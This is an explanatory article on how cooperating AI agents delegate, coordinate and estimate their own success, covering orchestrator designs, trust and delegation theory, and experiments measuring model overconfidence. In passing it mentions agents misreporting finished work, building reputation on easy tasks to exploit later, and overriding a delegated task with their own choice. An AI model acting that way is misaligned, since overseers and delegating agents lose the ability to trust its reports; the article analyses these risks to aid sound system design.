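# Delegation, coordination and self-assessment among cooperating AI agents

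## What delegation, coordination and self-assessment mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web search. Developers increasingly put several agents on one job, and the result depends on how well the agents share the work. Delegation means deciding whether to hand over part of the job, choosing who gets it, briefing them and using what they return. Coordination means fitting one's actions to those of other agents. Self-assessment is an agent's estimate of whether it can do a task correctly or has already done so. People do all three at work too, but they take a particular form in agents because of how developers build them.

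### Agents, harnesses and context windows

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and limits. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final answer to the user or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer.

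Developers do not use the terms "harness" and "scaffold" consistently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, gives the common formula that an agent is a model plus a harness, in which "harness" covers everything except the model. It adds that some developers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" only for the part that runs the loop. The distinction between model and harness matters for testing because either may cause a poor score. As the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model and the harness together.

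Each pass through the loop adds text to the prompt. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it can use in one call, counting both input and output. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, so a long job can fill the window. Codex handles this by replacing the history with a shorter version, which may drop a detail that matters later. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, a guide to agent teams in Anthropic's coding program, argues that problems start well before the window is full, because material from one part of a job interferes with the model's work on another.

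### Orchestrators and peers

One reason to use a team of agents is that each agent's context is limited. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system in which each agent searches in its own context window and passes on only a condensed version of what it found. Working in parallel also saves time, and a developer can use a cheap model for routine look-ups and a stronger or more specialised one for the analysis. The drawback is that every agent uses its own tokens, and the messages between agents use more.

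Suppose a bicycle maker wants a report on the market for electric bicycles in one country. A single agent could do the whole job, one step after another, or it could act as an orchestrator, which splits the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. It might give customer demand to one agent, competitors and their prices to another, and the cost of parts and import duties to a third. These three agents are called subagents, and each reports back to the orchestrator.

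Agents can also work as peers, on equal terms. Three peers might each write a chapter of the bicycle report in a shared folder and settle by message who covers what. (A peer can also be an agent able to take over a subtask from another.) Osmani describes both hierarchical and peer arrangements in Claude Code. Subagents report only to the agent that called them, while "teammates" can message each other directly and pick the next open item from a shared task list. A lead agent still sets up the team and can assign tasks, so the team is partly hierarchical.

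Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, call a team centralised if an orchestrator hands out the work, decentralised if the agents deal directly with one another, and hybrid if it combines the two. They call a team independent if the agents work in parallel without communicating and their results are combined only at the end. The natural comparison for any of these teams is the single-agent baseline, which is the result when one agent does the whole job. Without it, nobody can tell whether the team was worth the extra resources it used.

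### The steps of delegation

Delegating a task includes splitting it up, but Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that it also involves passing on authority and responsibility, matching tasks to abilities, and monitoring the work. Economists have long modelled the related problem of relying on someone whose aims differ from one's own. But much can go wrong even when all the agents have the same goal.

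An orchestrator first has to decide whether to delegate at all. Writing a brief and checking the answer both take effort, which Tomašev and colleagues count as part of the "delegation overhead". If a task is easy enough, doing it takes less effort than delegating it. Reading the annual reports of twenty bicycle makers probably justifies a brief, but converting one price from dollars to euros does not. The orchestrator also has to compare its own chance of success with that of the agent that would take over, so it needs a fair idea of both.

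The delegating agent then chooses who gets the task. Ability, tools, time and price all matter. A subagent with no access to trade statistics cannot supply import figures, however good its model is. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a capable agent may overrate the agent below it and give it a task that is too hard. The recipient may not object, since language models tend to go along with instructions.

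The briefing has to include everything the recipient needs. In Claude Code, for example, teammates do not inherit the lead agent's conversation history, so anything the user told the lead about the report's purpose is lost unless the lead repeats it. Anthropic recommends giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Its engineers learned this from short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The same could easily happen with the bicycle report. If the competitor subagent and the cost subagent are told only to "look into prices", both may collect retail prices and miss the cost of a motor.

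Finally, the orchestrator has to check the results and combine them. A subagent's report is not proof that it did the work. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A judgement that demand will keep growing is much harder to verify than a total, which anyone can recompute. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that an orchestrator keep splitting a task until each part has a result that someone can check. This makes errors easier to find, but it also leaves the orchestrator with more briefs to write and more results to combine.

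### How each skill can spoil the report

A vague brief is a failure of delegation, but coordination can fail even when the briefs are clear and every subagent is competent. Imagine that the demand subagent counts bicycles sold within the country in a calendar year, while the competitor subagent adds up the makers' revenue, including exports, for a financial year that ends in March. Both figures are correct, but if the orchestrator divides one by the other, the result will not be a valid average price because the figures cover different periods and markets. Agents working as peers also face a simpler version of the problem. Osmani notes that two teammates who edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes, and advises giving each its own set of files. This prevents overwriting but would not fix the mismatched years.

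Failures of self-assessment are harder to see. Suppose the cost subagent cannot find the current import duty, uses a rate from two years ago and reports it as certain, while the competitor subagent marks a correct price as doubtful. An orchestrator with time for only one check will check the price and miss the outdated rate.

The orchestrator can also misjudge its own abilities. It might overrate its sales forecasting and keep that part of the job when a subagent with a better model is available, or underrate itself and hand over work it could have done more efficiently. Either way, it can act sensibly on its estimates and still delegate badly because the estimates are wrong. This is why Tomašev and colleagues treat awareness of one's own capabilities as part of deciding how far to trust others.

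A person who reads every step might well notice an outdated duty, but teams of agents are useful largely because nobody has to do that. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that language model output increasingly goes straight to agents that act on it without supervision, and that one component's overconfident mistakes then pass into later steps. Even modest error rates add up. If three subagents each get their part right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three parts will be right only about 73% of the time.

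### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually measure self-assessment by asking an agent for the probability that it will succeed and comparing the answer with what happens. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes estimates that a model makes before a task from those it makes afterward. An advance estimate helps an agent decide whether to delegate, and a later one helps it decide whether the result needs checking. Models also assign internal probabilities to the words they produce, but other agents in a system see only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, so the confidence an agent expresses is what matters for teamwork.

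Take an agent that faces ten questions for the bicycle report. Each time it puts its chance of success at 80%, and it answers five correctly. Its overconfidence is its average predicted success minus its actual success rate, when that difference is positive:

80% − 50% = 30 percentage points.

Calibration is the extent to which stated probabilities match actual success rates, and this agent is poorly calibrated. Anyone who knows its record can easily correct for this by subtracting 30 points from each estimate. That lowers each estimate from 80% to 50%, which exactly matches the agent's success rate on these ten questions.

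The correction also doesn't help in deciding which answers to check, because all ten questions still have the same figure. The agent lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher estimates to the tasks it will solve than to those it will fail. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because it always states a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time.

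The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) presents it as a bet that, of one success and one failure drawn at random, the success had the higher estimate. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With five successes and five failures, there are 25 possible pairs. The agent that always answers 80% gives both members of every pair the same estimate, so all 25 are ties and its AUROC is 0.5.

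Two other agents also solve five of the ten questions and give an average estimate of 80%, so all three agents are overconfident by 30 points. But these two estimate 90% for some questions and 70% for the rest. Suppose each agent can pass questions to a colleague that answers 60% of them correctly, whichever questions it receives. Every estimate is above 60%, so at first no agent passes anything on, and each solves five. The table shows what changes after replacing each estimate with the agent's actual success rate on the questions where it gave that estimate.

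| Estimates before correction | AUROC | Estimates after correction | Expected number solved, with the colleague's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten questions | 0.5 | 50% for all ten | 6 |
| 90% for five questions (four solved), 70% for five (one solved) | 0.8 | 80% and 20% | 7 |
| 90% for the five it solves, 70% for the five it fails | 1 | 100% and 0% | 8 |

After the correction, the first agent does best by handing over every question, and the colleague solves six of them. The third agent keeps the five questions it can answer and hands over the other five, of which the colleague solves three. Correcting the overconfidence helps all three agents, but how much depends on how well each could already tell the questions it can answer from those it can't.

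Arithmetic on the stated estimates cannot turn the first agent into the third. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that raising every estimate by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, and the same holds for lowering them. Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, makes the general argument that AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a correction that preserves the order cannot improve it. Improving AUROC requires more information about the individual tasks, such as whether a question calls for a look-up or a forecast.

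Some studies report the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination in a single figure. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The agent that always says 80% scores 0.34, and the correction lowers this to 0.25. The third agent's score falls from 0.25 to 0. An uncorrected agent with perfect discrimination can therefore get the same score as a calibrated agent with none, which is a good reason to look at calibration and AUROC separately.

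Even the easy repair, marking down an agent's estimates, relies on a record of similar tasks. Doctors use such estimates to predict disease, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that a formula developed where a disease is common may overestimate the risk where it is rare. Likewise, an agent's record on looking up prices may be a poor guide to how far to mark down its sales forecasts. Ten questions are also far too few to go by. For a precise picture of calibration across the range of estimates, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the predicted event and 200 without.

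## What theory says about handing over work and acting together

Researchers studied delegation and coordination among computer programs decades before language models existed. Those programs had fixed abilities and exchanged messages in rigid formats, so theorists could define a good decision exactly. Much of their work applies to language-model agents, but some of it assumes that an agent knows what it can do.

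### Announcing, bidding and awarding

The best-known scheme is the contract net, which Smith devised for a network of separate processors ("nodes") with no central controller (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). A node with a task to hand out becomes its manager and announces it. The announcement contains a short description of the task, the conditions bidders must meet, the information a bid must include, and a deadline. Nodes that qualify compare announcements and bid on the task that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. A winner can split its task and become the manager for the parts, so a hierarchy forms as the work goes on.

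Smith demonstrated this in a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic. The managers are nodes with computing power but no sensors, and they announce that they need data from a certain area. Nodes with sensors wait until just before the deadline and then bid to the nearest manager, since short distances make communication easier. Each bid lists the node's position and sensors. The manager picks bidders mainly to cover its whole area with a good mix of sensor types, and distance matters less. If no node bids, the manager can ask the other nodes to reply at once whether they are busy, ineligible or ranking other tasks higher. It can then wait, loosen its conditions or do the task itself.

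In a bid, a node describes itself, and the protocol has no step for checking that description. This hardly matters for sensors, because a node either has the required type of sensor or doesn't. But an agent may not know whether it can find a particular bug or forecast next year's bicycle sales.

Suppose an orchestrator asks each bidder for its chance of success and picks the agent that gives the highest figure. One agent succeeds at such tasks 60% of the time and bids 65%. Another succeeds 40% of the time and bids 90%. The weaker agent wins, so the chance of success is 40% instead of 60%. If both had exaggerated by the same amount, the better agent would still have won, though the orchestrator might have handed over a task it should have kept.

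Picking the highest bid also creates overconfidence even when bids are accurate on average, which auction theorists call the winner's curse. Suppose three agents each have a 60% chance of success. Each independently estimates its chance at either 40% or 80%, with equal probability, so the estimates are right on average. The highest bid will be 80% unless all three agents say 40%, which happens one time in eight. The winning bid therefore averages 75%, or 15 points too high. With ten bidders it averages almost 80%.

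One remedy is to judge contractors on more than their bids. In *Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness*, Falcone, Pezzulo and colleagues (2005) simulated a contract net in which some agents chose contractors at random, some used only past performance, and some modelled each candidate's ability, its motivation and the effect of its surroundings. The last group had an advantage. A plausible reason is that a success rate combines results from easy and hard conditions, so it misleads when conditions change.

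### What an agent has to believe before it delegates

Smith's protocol covers how agents agree on a contract. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) examined what happens within the agents, and based a theory of cooperation on delegation and its counterpart, "adoption", in which one agent takes on another's goal. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, they define delegation as occurring when an agent needs or likes another agent's action and includes it in its own plan.

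This definition covers cases in which the other agent doesn't know that anyone is relying on it. An agent working on the bicycle report might skip the currency table because it expects a peer to produce one anyway. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation, as opposed to strict delegation, which is based on an agreement. Weak delegation saves a message, but the peer has promised nothing and may drop the table without telling anyone.

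Delegation can be closed, with every step laid down, or open, with only the result specified. Open delegation is often unavoidable because the delegating agent lacks the local knowledge to plan the steps. But an agent with more freedom is more likely to return something unexpected, even when it means to help. For example, a subagent asked to calculate an average price by dividing one sales figure by another might notice that the figures cover different years. It could do the division as asked, find matching figures first, or replace the average price with something it considers more useful. Falcone and Castelfranchi call disputes over such choices "collaborative conflicts" because they arise from the recipient's wish to help. The delegating agent must also decide whether to check the result itself, leave the check to the recipient, ask a third agent to do it, or skip it.

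Before delegating, an agent needs some trust in the recipient. Economists often treat trust as a single probability of success. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that this hides the reasons for it. They calculate the degree of trust as a product of three beliefs about the recipient:

trust = opportunity × ability × willingness.

If a subagent is certain to try, its probability of success is 0.63 whether opportunity is 0.9 and ability is 0.7, or the other way around. A stronger model would help most in the first case, while the subagent probably needs better access to data in the second, and a single probability would not show this difference. The formula assumes that the three factors are independent, which may be wrong if an agent that struggles with a task also gives up on it sooner.

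An agent that trusts too much gives work to incompetent partners, checks too little and leaves them too much freedom. One that trusts too little passes over good partners, checks more than it needs to and specifies tasks so tightly that the recipient cannot use what it knows. Castelfranchi and Falcone advise agents to stop gathering evidence about a partner once getting more would take more effort than it is worth.

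They also want the recipient to be confident, arguing that it is hard to trust someone who does not trust himself. Confidence is a doubtful sign in language models, since experiments have often found them overconfident. An agent's knowledge of what its actions depend on is a better basis for trust. In *Endowing Robots with Self-Modeling Abilities for Trustful Human-Robot Interactions*, Castelfranchi, Chella and colleagues gave a small humanoid robot this knowledge by linking each action to the facts it requires. While moving a box, the robot could report that its battery was too low or that it had dropped the box, but an agent that forecasts bicycle sales has no equivalent sensors to check.

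### A rule for delegating

With a few simplifications, the decision to delegate comes down to one comparison. Let V be the value of a successful result, and let failure be worth nothing. An agent that keeps the task can expect its own chance of success times V. If it hands the task to a peer, it can expect the peer's chance times V, minus the cost of briefing the peer and checking the answer. It should therefore hand over when

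peer's chance × V − cost > own chance × V.

In *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara compare expected values in much the same way, but their agent's alternative to delegating is to abstain for a known payoff. An agent that could do the task itself also has to estimate its own chance of success.

For example, an agent might have a task worth 10 that it can do itself or hand to a peer. The peer succeeds 60% of the time, and handing over the task lowers the expected payoff by 1. The agent's own chance of success is 30%, but it estimates 70%.

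| | Expected value according to the agent | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the task | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Hand it over | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 |

The agent keeps the task and loses 2 on average. An underconfident agent can lose just as much. If its true chance were 70% but it believed the chance was 30%, it would hand over the task and get 5 instead of 7.

In this example, the agent should hand over the task whenever its own chance of success is below 50%. If it had estimated its chance at 45%, it would have been overconfident by 15 points but lost nothing, because it would still have delegated. With an estimate of either 55% or 95%, it keeps the task and loses 2. The loss depends on how often an agent's errors push it over the threshold, which average overconfidence does not measure.

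An agent's opinion of its peer matters too. If the agent overrates both itself and the peer by 20 points, it compares 50% for itself with 80% for the peer and correctly hands over the task. Testing only how accurately agents rate themselves therefore can't show how well they will delegate.

Failure may also do damage, such as a wrong price in a published report. If the damage is D whoever fails, the rule becomes

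(peer's chance − own chance) × (V + D) > cost.

Higher stakes thus justify a higher handover cost, provided that the peer is actually better. With D at 20, the peer in the example is worth using at any handover cost below 9, compared with below 3 when failure does no damage.

Both versions of the rule require an estimate of the peer's ability, and there may be no evidence about a new peer. Burnett and colleagues point out that a whole system can get stuck this way, because agents that don't trust each other don't interact and so never learn whom to trust. One solution they explore is monitoring. An agent estimates how much one more good or bad observation would change the value of its next delegation, and monitors the recipient if that change exceeds the cost of monitoring. Watching a new subagent closely is therefore useful partly because it informs decisions about later tasks.

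### Coordination when each agent sees only part of the situation

The delegation rule covers one agent making one decision. When peers work side by side, the best choice for each depends on what the others do. Suppose two agents on the bicycle report must each choose between calendar-year and financial-year figures. The client wants calendar-year figures, so the result is worth 10 if both agents use them. It is worth 6 if both use financial-year figures, because the figures are still consistent with each other, and nothing if the agents choose differently.

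| | Agent B uses the calendar year | Agent B uses the financial year |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A uses the calendar year** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent A uses the financial year** | 0 | 6 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The agents can get stuck in the worse one. If B is using the financial year, A would only make things worse by switching to the calendar year.

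Now suppose the agents don't know which year the client wants, and both are equally likely. Each agent has a private clue that is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. If both follow their clues, they are both right 64% of the time, both wrong 4% of the time, and choose different years the other 32%. The average result is worth 6.64. If they ignore their clues and always use the calendar year, the average is 8. Each agent does better to ignore its clue, even though it is good evidence, because the other agent can't see it.

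If A sends its clue to B and both follow it, the average rises from 8, the most they could average without messages, to 9.2. But B may read the message too late, doubt it, or keep using the calendar year. If A follows its clue while B uses the calendar year, the average falls to 4.6. In this game, sending the clue raises the average above 8 only if B acts on it more than about 74% of the time.

The general model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

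- a set of states s, such as the year that the client wants;
- the actions open to each agent, which together form a joint action a;
- the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the state changes from s to s′ after the joint action;
- a reward R(s, a) that all the agents share;
- a private observation for each agent, with probabilities O(o | s′, a) for each combination o of observations;
- a number of steps, called the horizon.

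An agent's policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might make. The problem is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward. The agents share the same reward, but none of them can see everything the others have seen.

The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. If an agent has two possible actions at each step and makes one of two possible observations in between, then over three steps it may face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, which gives it 2⁷ = 128 possible policies. Over five steps it has about 2.1 billion, and two such agents have more than four quintillion pairs of policies. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents, so no algorithm can solve every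 case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

This result concerns the best possible policies in the worst case, and teams can often do well enough without optimal policies. If the agents agree on the calendar year before they start, they no longer need to predict each other on that point. Smith likewise recommended the contract net for relatively independent subtasks, which need little communication between the nodes that carry them out.

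### Working with unfamiliar partners

Agents can agree on conventions in advance only if someone prepares them together. Stone, Kaminka, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, posed the problem of ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with teammates it has never met and with whom it has no agreed strategy. To compare two agents, they proposed removing a random member from a team that can do the task and having each agent fill the gap in turn. The better agent is the one whose team scores higher over many tasks and teams. The test measures what an agent contributes to a team, which may differ from how well it works alone.

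In the bicycle example, a newcomer that always uses the calendar year might meet a partner that always uses the financial year, and together they would score 0 every time. The newcomer could raise the average to 8 by watching the partner for a few rounds and then switching to the financial year. Language-model agents can also ask in plain words, but as the game shows, asking only helps if the partner then does what it said it would.

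### Google DeepMind's framework

In February 2026 Google DeepMind published the framework by Tomašev and colleagues, which applies many of these ideas to present-day agents and sets out five requirements. A delegating agent should keep its information about the candidates up to date, including how busy they are and how full their context windows are. It should be able to move a task to another agent partway through. The system should record who did what, so that people can tell incompetence from malice. Markets should match tasks to agents, since the researchers doubt that central registries can cope with very large numbers of agents. Finally, the system should withstand individual failures, which is harder if most agents run on the same few models.

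The framework goes further on authority than the older theories do. An agent that delegates part of its task should grant only the permissions that part requires. If a subagent with full access to a company's sales database asks another agent to look up one price, the second agent should be able to read only the price table. For high-stakes work, permissions should last only as long as the task, and the system should withdraw them at once if an agent behaves suspiciously. Existing agent protocols only partly support this.

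Responsibility passes back up the chain of delegation. If agent A delegates to B, and B passes some of the work to C, B answers to A for C's mistakes and must itself seek redress from C. A long chain can leave the person who gave the original order with nobody to hold to account. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask that person for new authority.

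They list four ways to verify a result. The delegating agent can inspect it directly or pay a third party to audit it. For some computations, the agent that did the work can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the right program. Several agents can also judge the result, with a reward for those in the majority. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, A checks B's own work and relies on B's signed statement about C's.

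A signature shows who checked a result but not how well. Suppose C gets 20 of 100 results wrong, and B catches 15 of the errors and signs the other 85 results. Five of the results A receives are then wrong, and A can't tell which from the signatures. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a trusted third party certify B's checking, but someone must then measure how many errors B catches. Majority votes have a related weakness, because agents that share a model may agree on the same wrong answer.

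The framework also requires recipients to put down a deposit, which they can lose if their work is faulty. This should discourage deliberately false bids, but it may do little about sincere overconfidence. If the agent that has a 30% chance of success believes it has 70%, and it earns 5 for success and forfeits 5 for failure, it will bid because it expects to gain 2 on average, when it will actually lose 2 on average. Its record would eventually reveal the problem, unless it built up a good reputation on easy tasks, a tactic that Tomašev and colleagues warn about.

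They report no experiments and describe their suggested changes to existing protocols as illustrative. They accept that verification adds delay and expense, but they do not measure how large a task must be to justify the overhead of delegating it. They also do not test whether current models can judge a candidate's abilities well enough for the scheme to work. If models can't, more elaborate contracts will mostly add overhead.

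### Predictions that experiments can check

If agents follow the delegation rule, they will hand over fewer tasks as the overhead of delegating rises and more as the peer improves. Experimenters can vary both while keeping the task the same. They can also tell the agent its true success rate. If it then delegates well, faulty self-assessment caused its earlier losses. If it still keeps tasks that a peer would do better, more accurate estimates alone won't help.

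In auctions among agents, the gap between the winning bid and the winner's actual success rate should widen as more agents compete, even when their estimates are right on average. Choosing agents by their past results should narrow the gap, at least while new tasks resemble the old ones.

Working separately should hurt two agents' performance most when their parts of the task depend closely on each other. Messages should help only as far as they change what the recipient does, so an experiment has to compare the recipient's actions with and without them. Where agents often ignore messages, a convention fixed in advance should work better than messaging. Agents that do well with copies of themselves may do so because they share habits, in which case they should do worse with a partner built on a different model.

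## Experiments on whether agents can predict their own success

An agent that follows the delegation rule needs an estimate of its own chance of success. In some experiments, researchers ask a model for that estimate and compare it with the result. In others, they let the model attempt or decline a task and infer from its choices how well it can judge itself. They usually find that models are overconfident but have a modest ability to tell the tasks they will solve from those they will fail.

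### From quiz questions to tasks

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which found that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open-ended questions, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was correct, with encouraging results.

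They also trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, without looking at any proposed answer. This is closer to what a delegating agent needs, because the estimate is made before the work starts. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of questions, but were less well calibrated on them. P(IK) also rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint. A subagent's chance of success likewise depends on what the orchestrator puts in the brief.

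Unlike answering a quiz question, completing a task may take an agent dozens of tool calls, and the agent may learn what the task involves as it works. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) therefore replace P(IK) with P(IS), the probability that "I succeed" given the information available at the time. This estimate may change as the agent works, so experimenters have to decide when to ask for it.

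### Forecasts before short coding tasks

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues published three experiments. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. A model read each task and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving the task in a single attempt. In the prompt, the researchers warned that failing after an optimistic forecast would have serious consequences. The model attempted the task separately, so the researchers could compare its forecast with the result.

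The researchers tested Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. All of them overestimated their success rates, though most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning they distinguished tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail better than chance. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and several of them distinguished better than most of the Claude models. A developer who switches to a stronger model therefore can't assume its forecasts will be better.

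### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, the model acted as a contractor and received nine offers in a row, each for one coding task. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code had passed. All of this stayed in its context, so it could learn from earlier results.

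Barkan and colleagues drew the offers from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Each model went through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable offers, so exactly half the offers at every position were solvable. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would break even on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

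GPT-4.1 accepted about as many offers at the end as at the beginning, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Yet its AUROC didn't improve, and its average forecast fell only a little. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, with little or no gain in AUROC.

Declining work doesn't raise profit by itself. The average offer is worth nothing, so a model that declined half of them at random would still break even. If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable offers and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer in dollars is

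(a − b) ÷ 2.

The agent from the earlier example estimates a 90% chance of success on each of five tasks, of which it solves four, and 70% on each of another five, of which it solves one. It expects a profit whenever its estimate is above 50%, so it accepts all ten offers and breaks even. If it becomes more cautious and accepts only when its estimate is above 80%, it takes five offers, succeeds on four and earns $3. Its AUROC is 0.8 in both cases. The agent could already rank the tasks fairly well, but the ranking didn't affect which offers it accepted as long as every estimate was above the cut-off.

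The agent was right to accept all ten offers given its own estimates, just as the overconfident bidder described earlier was right to risk its deposit. In this experiment, though, overconfidence mainly made the models miss out on profit. If only a quarter of the offers had been solvable, accepting all of them would have lost an average of 50 cents per offer.

To find out whether the models' choices really followed from their estimates, Barkan and colleagues grouped the offers by how much money the model had at the time. For each group they looked for the cut-off that best separated accepted offers from declined ones, and these cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions. A cut-off also gives information about attitudes to risk. At the cut-off p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

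p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the model's profit so far and u(w) is the value that its choices imply it places on that profit. The researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. A model with no profit yet and a cut-off of 70% would then have u(−1) = −2.33, so losing a dollar would count more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. This is how Sonnet 3.5 could decline half the offers while its average forecast remained well above 50%.

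The set-up may have made the models look more consistent than they are. They had to write the decision directly after the estimate, on the same line, which makes it easy to match the two. The instructions also told them to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence, so some of their caution may have come from following instructions. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Wang and colleagues, who found that models' stated confidence failed to guide their decisions to abstain, even when the penalties for errors made abstaining the best choice.

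The choice of tasks is another limitation. All the models solved the same 271 tasks and failed the same 193, so a model could earn money just by recognising what is hard for models in general. An orchestrator choosing between itself and a peer needs to recognise tasks that only one of them can solve, and none of the contracts involved such tasks.

### Estimates during longer tasks

For their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a problem in an existing code repository. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

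Most models' estimates didn't improve as the models became familiar with a task, although the researchers had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their solutions than after the first tool call.

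The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. The models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which distinguished those tasks from the rest, but their confidence then slowly rose on the other tasks too. An orchestrator deciding whether to stop such an agent might do better to use an estimate from early in the job than one from near the end. AUROC recovered for several Sonnet models when they reviewed the submitted work.

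Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in February 2026. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated its chance of success. The second agent could read the repository but not run or change any code. Depending on the condition, it saw only the task description, part of the first agent's run, or the finished solution.

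Average confidence fell in all three models as the second agent saw more of the run. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. Claude solved 27% of the tasks, so it went from overconfident by 31 points to underconfident by 10.

Claude's confidence fell more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points), so its growing doubt did not help identify failures. Its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. A rule that stopped any run with a low estimate would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Gemini's AUROC instead rose from 0.49 to 0.64, although the model remained overconfident by 45 points.

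It isn't clear why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also gave the forecaster different roles. Barkan and colleagues asked a model about work it was still doing. Kaddour and colleagues showed a fresh agent the record of an unfinished job and asked it, among other things, to look for signs of confusion. Unfinished work may seem to be going badly, especially to an agent told to look for problems.

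### Judging finished work

All three models in the second study greatly overestimated the chance that a finished solution was correct. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the researchers report them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
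| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The intervals are wide because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. All but one interval extend to 0.5 or lower, so the agents may have hardly been able to tell their successes from their failures. The overconfidence is much too large to be due to sampling error.

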